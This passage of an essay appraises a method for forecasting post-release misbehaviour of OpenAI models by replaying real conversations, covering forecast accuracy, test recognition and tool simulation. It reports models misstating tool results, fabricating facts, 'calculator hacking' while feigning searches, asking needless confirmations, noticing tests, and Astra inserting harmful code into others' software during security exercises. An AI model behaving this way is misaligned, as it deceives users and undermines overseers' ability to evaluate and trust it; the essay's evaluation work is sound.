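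The simulation's forecasts were closer than the prompt-based ones for six of the nine behaviours, and their average score was better (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and the forecasts registered before the release were not significantly better than the prompts (p = 0.13). The correction weakened the researchers' own result. The simulation probably forecasts rates better than the selected prompts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on direction.

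### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The table shows, in cases per 100,000 replies, three behaviours for which the simulation was more accurate than this forecast and three for which it was less accurate.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
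| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was closer for 11, and its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). The score for a forecast rate p, when k of n real replies are bad, is

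−[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)] / n

and lower is better. An error on a common behaviour affects this score more than an equally large error on a rare one, so the overall result depends mostly on three behaviours. The simulation gained a lot on tool results and lost a lot on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge for fabricated facts is less precise than the others, and the simulation would have come out ahead without that behaviour. Of course, a forecaster can always look better by dropping a bad forecast afterwards.

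The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9. OpenAI regards the large changes as the most important to get right, which seems reasonable. But the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold on all 11, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

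The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across all three releases. It is this high mostly because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates was 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

#### Calculator hacking

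The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Based on the forecast, a developer would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence that the method can discover new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have detected it before that release. They call this evidence limited because the finding was made in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common.

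For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases and would be very unlikely to contain fewer than 10. The conclusion assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least 10 times. Its one success, with calculator hacking, isn't enough to establish that.

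### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulation (or from chance), since the model and the conversations are the same. The difference between this replay and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations. The errors multiply:

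forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / real rate)

As a made-up example, suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations was 30. The simulation halves the real rate, and using the older conversations raises the simulated rate by half. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.33.

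In the study, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the simulation's errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for the other behaviours. Some of the errors for the other behaviours were still too large to be due to chance.

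A developer can reduce the effect of a constant bias by comparing two simulations, one of the old model and one of the new. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which is about a third lower than GPT-5.2's real rate but almost the same as its simulated rate. The real rate then rose slightly, so the comparison between simulations was closer to what happened. OpenAI now reports its forecasts as comparisons between simulations.

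The real rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product's instructions. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which would probably help, but week-to-week variation would still limit how precise a forecast can be.

OpenAI has made such forecasts part of its routine testing, but this has so far added little evidence about their accuracy. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 couldn't be checked fairly because OpenAI had changed the simulation in the meantime. OpenAI is also testing its own method, though registering the forecasts and publishing the unfavourable comparison make the results more credible. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour.

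### Whether the model recognises a replay

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own replies and say whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated transcripts and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. In each of six groups of conventional evaluations, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests.

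The contrast is partly due to the choice of conventional evaluations, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and invented scenarios about scheming. The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI notes that many of its usual safety tests also come from real traffic and don't have this problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a replay is less recognisable than the Challenging Prompts, or how recognisable a good simulated attacker would be.

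Newer models may also be more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, so the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

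### Replaying tasks that use tools

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the commands.

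The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw the start of a task and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that simulates the tools the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to online services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

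This test is easier to pass than the comparisons with Petri's transcripts because both versions were identical before the final turn. The original transcript also helps less when a new model approaches the task differently. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, later win rates were 42% for Sol's own replays and 42.6% for Astra's.

There is some evidence that these forecasts are useful. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with the same model, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using Sol.

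### A public version for outsiders

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones from WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

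This result is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. In their companion study, which included two older models, Sheahan and Carroll report that replaying WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at about the rate seen in real use. The original conversations can't have contained this behaviour, so a replay can expose faults in a new model that the old model didn't have.

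But the errors could be large. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. For the six behaviours most connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is not surprising, since WildChat is mostly short chats without tools.

An outsider would also have a few disadvantages that OpenAI's researchers didn't. The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which companies don't publish. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty-related behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be chance. The replay also used the same safety systems as ChatGPT, which someone using a company's API may not get. The method might work less well for other companies' models, because the study checked only OpenAI's and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

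### What this says about simulated attackers

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from prompts that real users had written and OpenAI had selected. The study did not compare the simulation with a live attacker, so it doesn't show how well success rates from automated multi-turn attacks predict what happens after release. These rates may well predict prevalence poorly because the attacks concentrate on hard cases, which is also the main weakness of the Challenging Prompts. But an attacker that adapts to each model might at least avoid the ties that the extremism prompts produced.

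OpenAI could probably test this with data it already has. It runs adaptive multi-turn attackers against its new models and also measures misbehaviour after release. It could check, over several releases, whether models that resist these attackers better than their predecessors also give fewer harmful replies in real use.

Deployment simulation can't replace such attackers, because it regenerates only one reply. Suppose a misuser asks for something forbidden, the old model refuses, and the misuser leaves. The replay shows whether the new model also refuses that message, but not whether its refusal would have encouraged the misuser to try again or whether a second attempt would have worked. If the old model complied instead, the later messages in the log depend on help that the new model might not have given.

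Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That is plausible for ordinary conversations, which are mostly short, but it is weak evidence about the few users who keep changing their approach. Simulating more turns would also require a simulated user, so the forecast would depend on how realistic that user was.

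Like the public logs, the conversations probably leave out many of the most concerning users. The study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, which aren't kept in a user's history, and all API use.

Forecasts based on sampled conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 10 of them daily. If each could cause a disaster, the developer can't wait for one to turn up in a sample. A larger sample of conversations with older models also wouldn't reveal failures that depend on abilities those models lacked.

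Stress tests can deliberately create rare or new situations. For Astra, OpenAI still runs multi-turn attackers that adjust their strategy to the model's answers, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. It also uses simulated users in long conversations about mental health and self-harm, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

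Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, included in the same OpenAI system card, illustrate the difference. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. The replay of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks produced only 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and none at the highest level of severity. Ordinary work rarely puts a model in a situation like the institute's, so the replay was very unlikely to reveal this behaviour. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.
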